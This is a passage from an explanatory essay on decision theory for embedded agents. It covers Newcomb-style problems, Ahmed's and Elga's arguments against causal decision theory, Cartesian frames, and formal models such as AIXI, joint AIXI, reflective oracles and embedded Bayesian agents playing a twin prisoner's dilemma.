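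A causal decision theorist can reply that her hypotheses need not include everything Fred knows. For Newcomb's problem, they need only specify whether the box is full and that her choice does not affect its contents. She can then say that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as usual. This reply works only if it makes sense to suppose that the program gave a different output while the contents of the box stayed the same.

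Suppose the agent knows it will take both boxes, and the predictor has worked this out from the agent's program and left the opaque box empty. If we imagine that the program had taken one box but hold the prediction fixed, the agent would have received nothing. If we imagine that the prediction changed with the program's output, the agent would have received $1,000,000. Both suppositions contradict a theorem about the program, so the theorems do not determine which is right. EDT could give either answer, depending on the conditional probabilities it was given for impossible acts. For this agent, the dispute between EDT and CDT is replaced by a dispute about how to reason from a logically false supposition.

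### Choices that depend on chance

The agent might avoid this difficulty if its choice depends on chance, for instance because its hardware contains a quantum randomizer. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, argues that Newcomb's paradox would arise as before, since the predictor needs to know only the probabilities of the various choices. (He adds that one might doubt whether a predictor could learn the state of a brain in enough detail, given that quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown state.)

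Suppose that the agent's program takes one box with probability p, and that the predictor, who knows p, uses a separate random device to fill the box with the same probability. If p is 0.7 and the agent knows it, the result of its own randomizer is no evidence about the box:

- One box: 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000
- Both boxes: 0.7 × $1,001,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $701,000

EDT and CDT both prefer the second result. But if the agent can choose p, the original problem returns. On average it gets

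p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

which is highest when p = 1. EDT therefore recommends taking one box for certain. CDT treats the contents of the box as already settled and recommends p = 0. If the agent is omniscient and knows its own program, it also knows which p it will choose, and every other value has a probability of 0. Chance has merely moved the difficulty from the choice of a box to the choice of a probability.

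The philosopher Reuben Stern considers agents whose choices are unpredictable in a stronger sense, where the predictor does not know even the probabilities. Under EDT, such an agent should keep the money, because doing so is no longer evidence about the prediction. Stern infers that the dispute between the two theories is really about the nature of choice. Gallow disagrees, arguing that predictability matters only to EDT, since a causal decision theorist keeps the money whether or not anyone can predict her.

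Another of Gallow's examples, based on a case of Ahmed's, is a choice between two vials, one of which contains poison. The predictor has put the poison in the vial she expects you to choose, and she is right 60% of the time. For a small fee, you can let a coin decide, and she cannot predict how it will land. You have a 40% chance of surviving if you choose a vial yourself and a 50% chance if you use the coin, so EDT requires you to pay the fee, but CDT forbids it. Joyce, who defends CDT here, says that you should deliberate until you are equally likely to take either vial. At that point each has a 50% chance of being safe, so paying for the coin would gain you nothing. You then "pick" one by a process that doesn't depend on how good the options are.

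Gallow is not persuaded, because the picking process is still 60% likely to lead you to the poison. You could know exactly what you believe and desire at the end of deliberation and still not know which vial you will pick, while the predictor has some idea. Knowing all of logic would not help either, unless you also knew enough about the picking process to deduce its result. So the metatickle fails to screen off the prediction in this case, even for someone who has reasoned as well as Joyce's theory allows.

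### When the agent can work out the prediction

If a logically omniscient agent also knows the predictor's program and the data the predictor used, it can deduce the prediction and so knows what is in the opaque box. Since the agent is already certain of the prediction, no act can be evidence about it, and EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes.

But the predictor can anticipate this. Even a simple predictor with far less computing power than the agent may be able to see that anyone who works out the prediction will take both boxes, whatever the prediction is. If so, it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not work out the prediction might have taken one box and received the million. This is the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which a user named cousin_it described on the forum LessWrong in 2011. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates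 Predictor* page lists several later attempts to deal with it.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models of the problem. They use two sets of axioms: Peano arithmetic, and the stronger system ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about either system. In both models, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of the former. The agent follows these rules:

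1. Look for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000. If there is one, perform that act.
2. If not, look in the same way for proofs of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0.
3. If none of these searches succeeds, take both boxes.

In one of the models, the agent searches only for proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, while the predictor can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The agent cannot simulate the predictor's search. But the agent's own search always ends, so Peano arithmetic contains a proof of what it does, which traces its program step by step. ZFC can also prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about the agent's action is true. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does, and hence that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it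 takes one box and receives the $1,000,000.

The other model swaps the two search methods. The predictor now has the stronger axioms but a limit on the length of its proofs, and the agent can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The agent can therefore follow the predictor's whole search and learn the result. If the opaque box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000, and it again takes both. The predictor can prove all of this within its limit, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

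The agents in these models use a proof-based version of UDT, which its supporters designed partly to get the million. Whether the second agent makes a mistake is open to dispute. A commenter on the post points out that the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $0 but cannot prove that it leads to $1,000,000. Because the agent does not take one box, both statements are true under formal logic's definition of "if", and the agent happens to prove only the first.

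Neither agent is logically omniscient, but an omniscient agent would be worse off than the second one in an important respect. A limited agent might escape by committing to one box before it works out the prediction, or by never working it out. An omniscient agent can do neither, because it knows the prediction from the start. If the predictor's data include the agent's own program, the agent will also know its own choice, and the problem of supposing something logically false returns.

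### Which disputes survive

EDT and CDT still disagree when the predictor has information about the agent's choice that the agent lacks. An agent that knows all of logic can lack this information, so the tickle defence would not settle the dispute even among logically omniscient agents. The defence has to assume idealized self-knowledge, which the axioms of probability do not guarantee. When the agent does know enough about itself, or can work out the prediction, EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes, but for different reasons. An evidential decision theorist takes both because her choice no longer gives her evidence about the prediction, and she would go back to taking one box if it did.

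FDT's disagreement with both of them does not depend on this kind of ignorance. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. Schwarz thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes, which guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, though he accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think one-boxing is rational because agents who do it end up richer. Neither side is missing any fact about the boxes, and the agent would learn nothing more about them by becoming better at logic or more self-aware.

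Demski explains the one-boxers' reasoning in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. In this version, the predictor responds to the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The choice looks very different to someone assessing that policy than to someone assessing a single act with the money already in view.

This may be closer to what many ordinary one-boxers have in mind. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few one-boxers reasoned like evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many agreed that their arguments also support taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case where an evidential decision theorist would take both.

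## Does standard decision theory place the agent outside its world?

Every calculation for Newcomb's problem starts from a table with a payoff for each pairing of an act with a state of the boxes. Demski and Garrabrant question whether an agent inside its world can have such a table. They point out that decision theorists and AI researchers usually look for the act a that maximizes some function f(a). This assumes that outcomes are a function of acts, meaning that each available act has a definite result. Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, can rely on this assumption, but Emmy, who lives inside her world, "doesn't have a function". To them, maximizing over acts in Emmy's situation looks like a type error, a programmer's term for giving a procedure the wrong kind of input.

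The charge does not depend on how much logic the agent knows. But it fits some theories better than others, because Savage, Jeffrey, Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl each treat acts differently.

### Savage and Jeffrey

The charge fits Savage best, since his acts are functions that assign a consequence to every state. In the omelette problem, the state settles whether the sixth egg is rotten, but it cannot also settle what the cook does. If one state were "the egg is good and the cook throws it away", breaking the egg into the bowl would need a consequence in that state, and it has none. Savage therefore has to leave the cook's choice out of his description of the world. He also uses the same probabilities for the states whichever act the cook is considering, so her act can never be evidence about the egg.

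Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition, just as "it will rain" is a proposition. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) quotes his definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The agent assigns probabilities to possible worlds that contain both her and her act. She values an act by what she should expect given that she performs it, and she could value rain in the same way.

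Jeffrey's agent still maximizes a function of her acts, but she calculates it from her own beliefs, so the theory doesn't need facts about what would have happened if she had acted differently. Only the list of options still separates her from her world. She assigns probabilities both to rain and to taking an umbrella, but these don't indicate which of the two she controls, so the theorist has to specify that separately.

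### Lewis and Pearl

Lewis's "dependency hypotheses", which are hypotheses about what depends on the agent's act, bring back something closer to f. Newcomb's problem has two. Under the first, the agent would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Under the second, she would get $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 respectively.

Each hypothesis is a function from acts to outcomes, and Demski and Garrabrant think an embedded agent lacks such a function. But Lewis's agent doesn't have to know which function is right. She gives each a probability, just as she does with other propositions about the world she lives in. This answers part of the charge, but the rest is harder to answer because the hypotheses concern what would happen if she acted in various ways, and she can observe only the result of the act she performs.

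Pearl represents causes with a graph. Suppose that some hidden state s influences both the agent's act a and the outcome e, and that the act also influences the outcome. The probabilities then break up into three factors:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the act. To work out what an act would cause, Pearl's "do-operator" deletes this factor and sets a to the act in question:

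P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The graph includes both the act and its causes, so the agent is part of the modelled world, but the calculation treats her act as though it had no causes.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such a graph to compare the theories. In its version of the smoking lesion problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, and that 80% of hosts would pet the kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10.

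| | Chance of parasite if she pets | Chance if she doesn't | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 80% | 20% | −7 | −2 |
| CDT | 50% | 50% | −4 | −5 |

Savage's theory, as Everitt and colleagues formulate it, requires the probabilities of each act's outcomes as input. Supplying the first row gives EDT's advice and supplying the second gives CDT's, so the input is exactly what EDT and CDT disagree about. Everitt and colleagues call Savage's theory dualistic, and they count EDT and CDT as non-dualistic because both can use a model in which the world contains information about the agent.

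This classification is fair, but Everitt and colleagues' model keeps some of the boundary that Demski and Garrabrant object to. The agent still has a fixed list of possible actions and observations and a ready-made model of the environment. The environment model must also give every action a positive probability, even though the agent follows a deterministic policy. Everitt and colleagues accept that "model and reality will disagree" on this point. They also find that CDT has only one natural extension to repeated actions, while EDT splits into two theories because the agent can treat either its next action or its entire policy as evidence.

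### A boundary the agent draws

A defender of CDT could admit that the theory cuts acts off from their causes, but deny that this is a claim about physics. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, observes that people evaluate choices this way all the time, reasoning forward from a choice to its effects and ignoring whatever might have led to it. Suppose Jack can take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody thinks this is a reason for him to hire it. People treat the choice as an intervention from outside the natural order, which Schwarz says "looks crazy" as a description of how choices come about.

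Schwarz then asks how one might design a robot. Sending a current down the red wire usually raises its left arm, though not if a wall is in the way. He would give the robot a stock of basic commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and a database of what each is likely to cause in various circumstances. The database would contain nothing about what causes the commands. If it did, the robot might choose X₂ merely because it preferred the past that would have led to X₂, even though it cannot influence the past. The robot therefore does well to represent its choices as coming from outside the physical world, although it is wholly part of that world.

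This is a good argument for some boundary, but where to put it depends on what the robot will encounter. Yudkowsky and Soares would want a robot that meets copies of itself to treat its choice as also settling theirs. The robot could not do that if its database linked each command only to the effects of its own wires.

Huw Price has a more general account of why agents think this way. In *Foreign Perspectives on the Causal Realm*, he argues that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent, somewhat as "nearby" depends on where the speaker is. Ismael (2015) describes Price's main thought experiment in *How do causes depend on us*. In some region of the universe, entropy might decrease in the direction we call the future. Creatures there might remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. They would think that events we call later cause events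 we call earlier, and Price considers their view as valid as ours.

Ismael grants that such creatures are possible but thinks they may mean something different by "cause". Ismael holds that our concept picks out an objective structure, one of many in the physical world, and that facts about human beings explain why this one matters to them. The philosopher James Woodward had already stressed that coin tosses and randomized trials can also separate a variable from its usual causes without involving an agent's viewpoint. In a later reply, *The practical arrow*, Price insists on a sharp distinction between agents and mere observers, even observers who include themselves in what they observe. He thinks our inability to affect the past partly reflects the direction in which we act.

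Demski and Garrabrant partly anticipate this reply. They posed the five-and-ten problem by describing the situation first and then supplying an agent for it. If one agent did badly, they could try another. They acknowledge that anyone who does this has already divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which they call most of the work. They also ask whether the set-up misleads them into thinking there are correct answers about what other acts would lead to. But they don't think it would help to call those answers the agent's own inventions, because intelligent agents do make decisions somehow, and this would not explain how.

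Price and Ismael can explain why an agent inside the world would draw a boundary and why doing so need not be a mistake, but they don't provide a procedure for drawing it. Schwarz's robot has a designer who knows which wires belong to the robot, whereas an agent that has to find itself in its own model of the world has no such help. In the twin case, it would find two equally good candidates.

### Cartesian frames

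Two years after *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant helped to develop a theory that takes free choice as its starting point. In *Cartesian Frames*, a frame consists of a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pairing of an act with a state:

A × E → W

One ordinary decision table describes a driver's choice between a seaside road and a highway, with numbers that measure how much she likes each result.

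| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a road through the countryside that is worth 6 in any weather, she has a new frame with an extra row. The theory's main tool for relating one frame to another is a "morphism", which consists of a function g from acts in the first frame to acts in the second, and a function h from states in the second frame back to states in the first. For every act a in the first frame and every state f in the second, act a in state h(f) must give the same result as act g(a) in state f. Here, g maps each of the driver's old roads to the same road in the larger table, and h maps each kind of weather to itself, so the results match.

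The same world can have many frames. The agent may be a corporation in one frame and only its sales department in another, with the rest of the corporation in the environment. A person who has made a binding commitment has fewer options than before, so in the theory she is a "subagent" of her earlier self. Swapping the rows and columns turns the environment into the agent, and the mathematics works just as well. Garrabrant and colleagues, like Savage, treat two acts as effectively the same if they have the same result in every state.

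So one of the two people who made the charge went on to use a boundary himself. His boundary, however, is one of many possible divisions of the world, and his theory can describe how they are related. This suggests a narrower complaint, that standard decision theory starts from a single division and does not explain where it comes from. Cartesian frames do not fully answer this complaint either, because each frame still assumes that its agent can choose freely.

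A frame also needs a possible world for every pairing of an act with a state. In Newcomb's problem, one of these is a world where the agent takes both boxes and finds the million, which a perfect predictor would have prevented. If the laws of nature are deterministic, no possible world has the same past and laws but a different act, so some pairings may be impossible. Toby Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) that this leaves the expected utilities undefined, because an impossible pairing has no sensible utility but still gets a positive probability in the reasoning behind two-boxing.

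### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, used this difficulty to construct two bets. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes the first, in which Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her hand or lower it, and her payoff depends on a proposition P about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is true if that state, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand now.

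| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect what happened 10 million years before Christ. Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it whether P is true or false, so under CDT she should raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this beforehand, so under EDT she should lower it.

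CDT gives weight to the $10 because of how its defenders usually interpret "if she raised her hand". On Lewis's account, the relevant worlds match the actual one until shortly before the act. If she actually lowers her hand, then in those worlds a "small miracle" breaks the actual laws, perhaps by making one extra neuron fire, and she raises it. Ahmed points out that raising her hand therefore amounts to a bet at 10 to 1 that someone is about to break a law of nature, which she is certain will not happen.

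The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is more damaging to CDT. Many philosophers are happy to take both boxes, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, preferred the winning bet. The causal decision theorists among them denied that CDT recommends the other bet. Suzie also needs to believe only in determinism, which many sensible people accept, and not in a fantastic predictor.

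Schwarz does not share the intuition about this bet. He thinks Ahmed's informal version is misleading because it describes P as the hypothesis that the past causes her to lower her hand. That would imply that she lowers it, so it is not clear that P is outside her control. Ahmed's precise version avoids the word "cause", and P can then be true in a world where she raises her hand, as long as that world's past would have made her lower it under the actual laws.

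The problem remains without determinism. Suppose the laws make it only 80% likely that Suzie's act matches a past event Q, where matching means lowering her hand if Q happened and raising it if it did not. Raising pays $3 if Q happened and costs $1 if it did not. Lowering pays $1 if Q happened and costs $3 if it did not. CDT again recommends raising, which is $2 better in either case. But she should expect to lose $0.20 given that she raises her hand (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1), and to gain $0.20 given that she lowers it.

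Suzie's difficulty does not come from logical omniscience. She knows that the past and the laws determine her act, but she does not know the details of either and could not deduce her choice from them.

### Betting on the laws

In the second kind of bet, a scientist is almost certain that a system of deterministic laws, L, is true. She has to end her paper by endorsing or denying L and cares only about being right. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) explains why standard CDT allows her to deny it.

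Suppose that L is true and that she will endorse it. If she denied it instead, the past would have been the same, so the laws would have to be different. L would then be false, and she would be right to deny it. Now suppose that L is true and that she will deny it. If she endorsed it instead, L would again have to be false, so she would be wrong. So whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it, and CDT can never favour endorsing it.

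Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that an obvious remedy, holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, leads to a similar problem. He offers Suzie a new bet with the same payoffs, on whether the laws of nature and the world's actual state at noon yesterday together make it necessary that she lowers her hand. If supposing a different act never changes the laws, it never changes the answer, and CDT again tells her to take the losing side.

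Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble is much more general. He considers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. These include EDT and both Gibbard and Harper's and Lewis's versions of CDT. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, together with D, it entails that you raise your hand now. You face two problems:

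- In the first, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, so you should presumably raise it.
- In the second, you gain M if H is true, and a bonus T if you keep your hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, and a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down, however small T is compared with M.

If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H must be false. The probabilities on each supposition therefore look like this:

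| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising your hand is right with probability a, and keeping it down is right with probability d + f. You should raise it only if a > d + f. In the second, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down can be better for every positive T only if d is at least a + b. But then

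a > d + f ≥ a + b + f

so b + f would have to be negative, and probabilities cannot be. No theory of this kind can give the intuitive answer to the first problem and the causalist answer to the second. Elga does not decide which assumption to give up, and admits that as a causal decision theorist he wishes he did not have to choose.

### How causal decision theorists reply

Elga reports that James Joyce rejects the case about the past as a genuine Newcomb problem, so the argument for two-boxing would not apply to it. Price's theory of causation allows a different answer. If a cause is whatever an agent can use as a handle, then Suzie's act may count as a cause of the distant past, and under CDT she should then make the winning bet. Ahmed objects that every human act would then be a cause of all the past events that determined it, though he invites anyone who can believe this to accept it.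 A defender of CDT who appeals to the agent's standpoint here may have to accept that consequence.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, prefer to change the calculation. In their example, Simone is offered a bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, it determines that she will not bet. Under CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson would have her ignore any outcome she knows would require a violation of the laws of nature. That leaves only the loss of $10, so she should refuse.

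The same rule deletes the $10 and the −$10 from Suzie's table, so she lowers her hand. Ahmed had argued that anyone who deletes those entries has given up CDT. Sandgren and Williamson answer that their theory agrees with CDT in ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem, where the agent doesn't know which outcomes would break a law. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend taking two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

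Kment gives up that aim. In his theory, the agent applies EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they do not. She then averages the two results, weighting each by how probable she thinks its assumption is. The theory gives the intuitive verdict on Ahmed's bets but departs from standard CDT in some Newcomb problems.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco instead disputes Elga's assumption that you bring the same probabilities to both problems. Fusco uses the example of a traveller who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo while Death waits in the city where she is predicted to go. As she leans toward Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death is there. Similarly, learning which prizes are on offer can change how likely you think you are to raise your hand, and with it your opinion about what the laws predict.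 If so, the letters in Elga's table can stand for different numbers in the two problems, and the contradiction disappears. This requires accepting that your opinions about the world depend partly on what you stand to win, which Fusco regards as a modest exception to the usual separation of belief and desire.

For the scientist's bet, Williamson and Sandgren suggest either reading L as a claim specifically about the actual world's laws, or allowing impossible worlds. In an impossible world, the past and the laws can stay as they are while she does something that they rule out. Such worlds must not contain more contradictions than necessary, or anything could happen in them. A world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle, which is provably impossible, is much more like ours than a world where every statement is true. Under CDT with suitable rules for comparing such worlds, the scientist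 should endorse the laws she believes in.

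## What happens in formal models that put the agent inside its world?

AIXI, the standard model of a Cartesian agent, is precise enough that researchers can remove the boundary between the agent and its world and prove what changes. The resulting agents still have unlimited computing power, so their difficulties come from being inside the world rather than from limited time or memory.

### Why AIXI's worlds cannot contain AIXI

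AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI performs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a policy π and an environment ν, let V(π, ν) be the total reward that π can expect in ν, and let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about 1/1,000,000. As percepts arrive, AIXI shifts weight toward the environments that predicted them best.

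This works well if the true environment is on AIXI's list. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives positive probability to the true description of its world, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The world need not be stable or repetitive, so the theorem also covers worlds in which other agents are learning. If the true environment has a 100-bit program, AIXI's expected prediction errors over all time add up to at most about 100 bits, on a standard measure from information theory.

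AIXI's list contains the environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. AIXI itself is harder to compute than these environments. Roughly speaking, it has to determine which of two actions has the higher value, and a computer whose estimates of both can only rise can never rule out that the lower one will overtake the other. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not on the list, so the theorem does not apply to it.

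Adding the missing world does not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why with two agents, each with a list of policies the other might follow. Suppose the first agent's actual policy is missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, so the second agent's best policy may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may then change the first agent's best policy again. The "grain-of-truth problem" is to find a large list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that same list.

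### Joint AIXI

Many researchers assumed that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent, but Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examined the most direct way of embedding it. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as inputs from outside. Their "joint AIXI" treats the history of actions and percepts as a single sequence produced by an unknown program, and predicts both with one universal distribution, which again favours short programs.

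As a result, the agent's own actions become evidence about its world. Suppose only two programs remain, with equal probability. In one, the agent presses a button 90% of the time and always gets a reward. In the other, it presses the button 10% of the time and never gets a reward. The button has no effect on the reward. Ordinary AIXI would expect a reward with probability 0.5 whatever it did. Joint AIXI expects one with probability 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it presses. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

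Joint AIXI still has no grain of truth, because it predicts its actions as if a program on its list produced them but chooses them by maximizing expected reward, which no program on the list can do. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about how joint AIXI would act, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks its actions.

In the main example, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its percept copies that output. A person would notice the pattern within a few rounds, and ordinary AIXI would learn it as quickly, because "percepts copy actions" is a simple hypothesis that is never wrong. But for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's probability that the next percept will be a copy keeps falling below a fixed level, such as 0.9, however long the pattern has lasted. This happens only with sequences that no computer program could generate.

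Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair, called normalization. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next bit can add to less than 1, because some programs stop or run forever without producing another bit. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, which leaves 0.3 for no further output. Normalization divides the first two numbers by their sum, giving 0.86 and 0.14. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment on AIXI's list, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

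Together, the two results suggest that the failure is milder than it first appears. Normalization fixes it, so the original agent's probability for the wrong percept in the copying world must shrink to zero. However, the agent keeps giving substantial probability to programs that will never produce another percept.

The adversary is also a strong assumption. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one of the harmful sequences. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the usual guarantees fail when AIXI predicts its own actions in this way, but they say they do not know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

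They also mention an alternative that keeps all the same programs but scores each only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. An adversary then gains nothing by choosing unusual actions, and the agent can learn anything that ordinary AIXI can. They describe this mixture as giving some weight to both CDT and EDT, while updating those weights by the standards of CDT.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

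Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around the grain-of-truth problem in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle cannot answer every such question about machines that use it, so theorists usually add a second oracle for those machines, then a third, and so on. Their "reflective oracle" avoids this hierarchy. Someone can ask it whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that machine also consults the oracle.

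The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the machine would always do the opposite. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and neither answer is an error. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such queries at once.

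A reflective version of AIXI considers every environment that a machine with access to the oracle could produce. The agent is itself such a machine, so these environments include worlds that contain other agents of its kind, and each agent can learn to predict the others. A computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

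Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is also uncertain about which policy it is following. At each step it picks the action that looks best assuming it will then behave as its model of itself predicts, rather than planning its whole future. Once it learns that it always improves on its predicted behaviour by looking one step ahead, its predictions include that improvement. Looking one step ahead then amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

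Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that its true policy is among those it considers. They did not show how to meet this condition, but reflective oracles provide a suitable class of policies. Another is that the agent's model of itself remains reasonably good after actions the agent would not normally take. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold for every reasonable class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this with an agent that has a grain of truth and a prior that favours short programs, yet never reaches the best policy. The counterexample depends on a special choice of programming language, which determines which programs count as short. The paper notes that Wyeth had independently indicated the same failure, without a rigorous proof, in a later post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency: AEDT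 w.r.t. rOSI*.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about its environment. Learning about its own policy therefore doesn't change its beliefs about any other agent's policy, even when it is playing against a copy of itself.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has a list of "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent revises its probabilities for these universes after each action and each percept. It evaluates an action by what it should expect given that it performs that action, as EDT recommends.

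Most of the theorems rely on two assumptions. The agent must have a grain of truth, which here means giving positive probability to the universe that contains both the agent and everything else. It must also have a "grain of uncertainty", which means giving every possible action a positive probability after every history. The second assumption prevents the 0/0 problem, and the agent can satisfy it by giving positive probability to a universe in which everything happens at random.

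Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth with either a reflective oracle or a new device, the "reflective universal inductor". Users can query the inductor directly for the predictions of a universal mixture of programs, all of which can consult the inductor too. The inductor leaves programs that never finish out of its predictions, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. In return, the inductor's users must all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, although this number can grow over time.

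Either device lets an agent predict another agent that is predicting it, without simulating an endless series of predictions. But all the agents must consult the same device, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and leave the problem of doing without it to future work.

### Twins who do not know that they are twins

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. In each round, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation.

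Neither agent knows at first that the other is a copy. Let c be an agent's current probability that it is. If the other agent is not a copy, it chooses independently and cooperates with some probability r. The agent then calculates:

- Cooperate: 2 × [c + (1 − c) × r]
- Defect: 1 + 2 × (1 − c) × r

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

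Suppose each agent starts with c = 10%. Both defect in the first round, and each sees that the other made the same choice. Suppose also that an unrelated player would have had a 50% chance of matching in each of the first four rounds. The probability that the other agent is a copy then rises as follows:

| Matching rounds so far | Chance of this from an unrelated player | Probability of a copy | Next move |
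|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 6.25% | 64% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. An agent in this position does not need to be told that it has a twin, though agents in the philosophical literature usually are.

However, the outcome depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gives unrelated players a 20% chance of defecting forever against a defector. Then the second column never falls below 20%, and the probability that the other player is a copy never rises above 36%, no matter how many rounds of mutual defection the agents observe. Two identical agents with this prior therefore defect forever.

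### What the agents converge to

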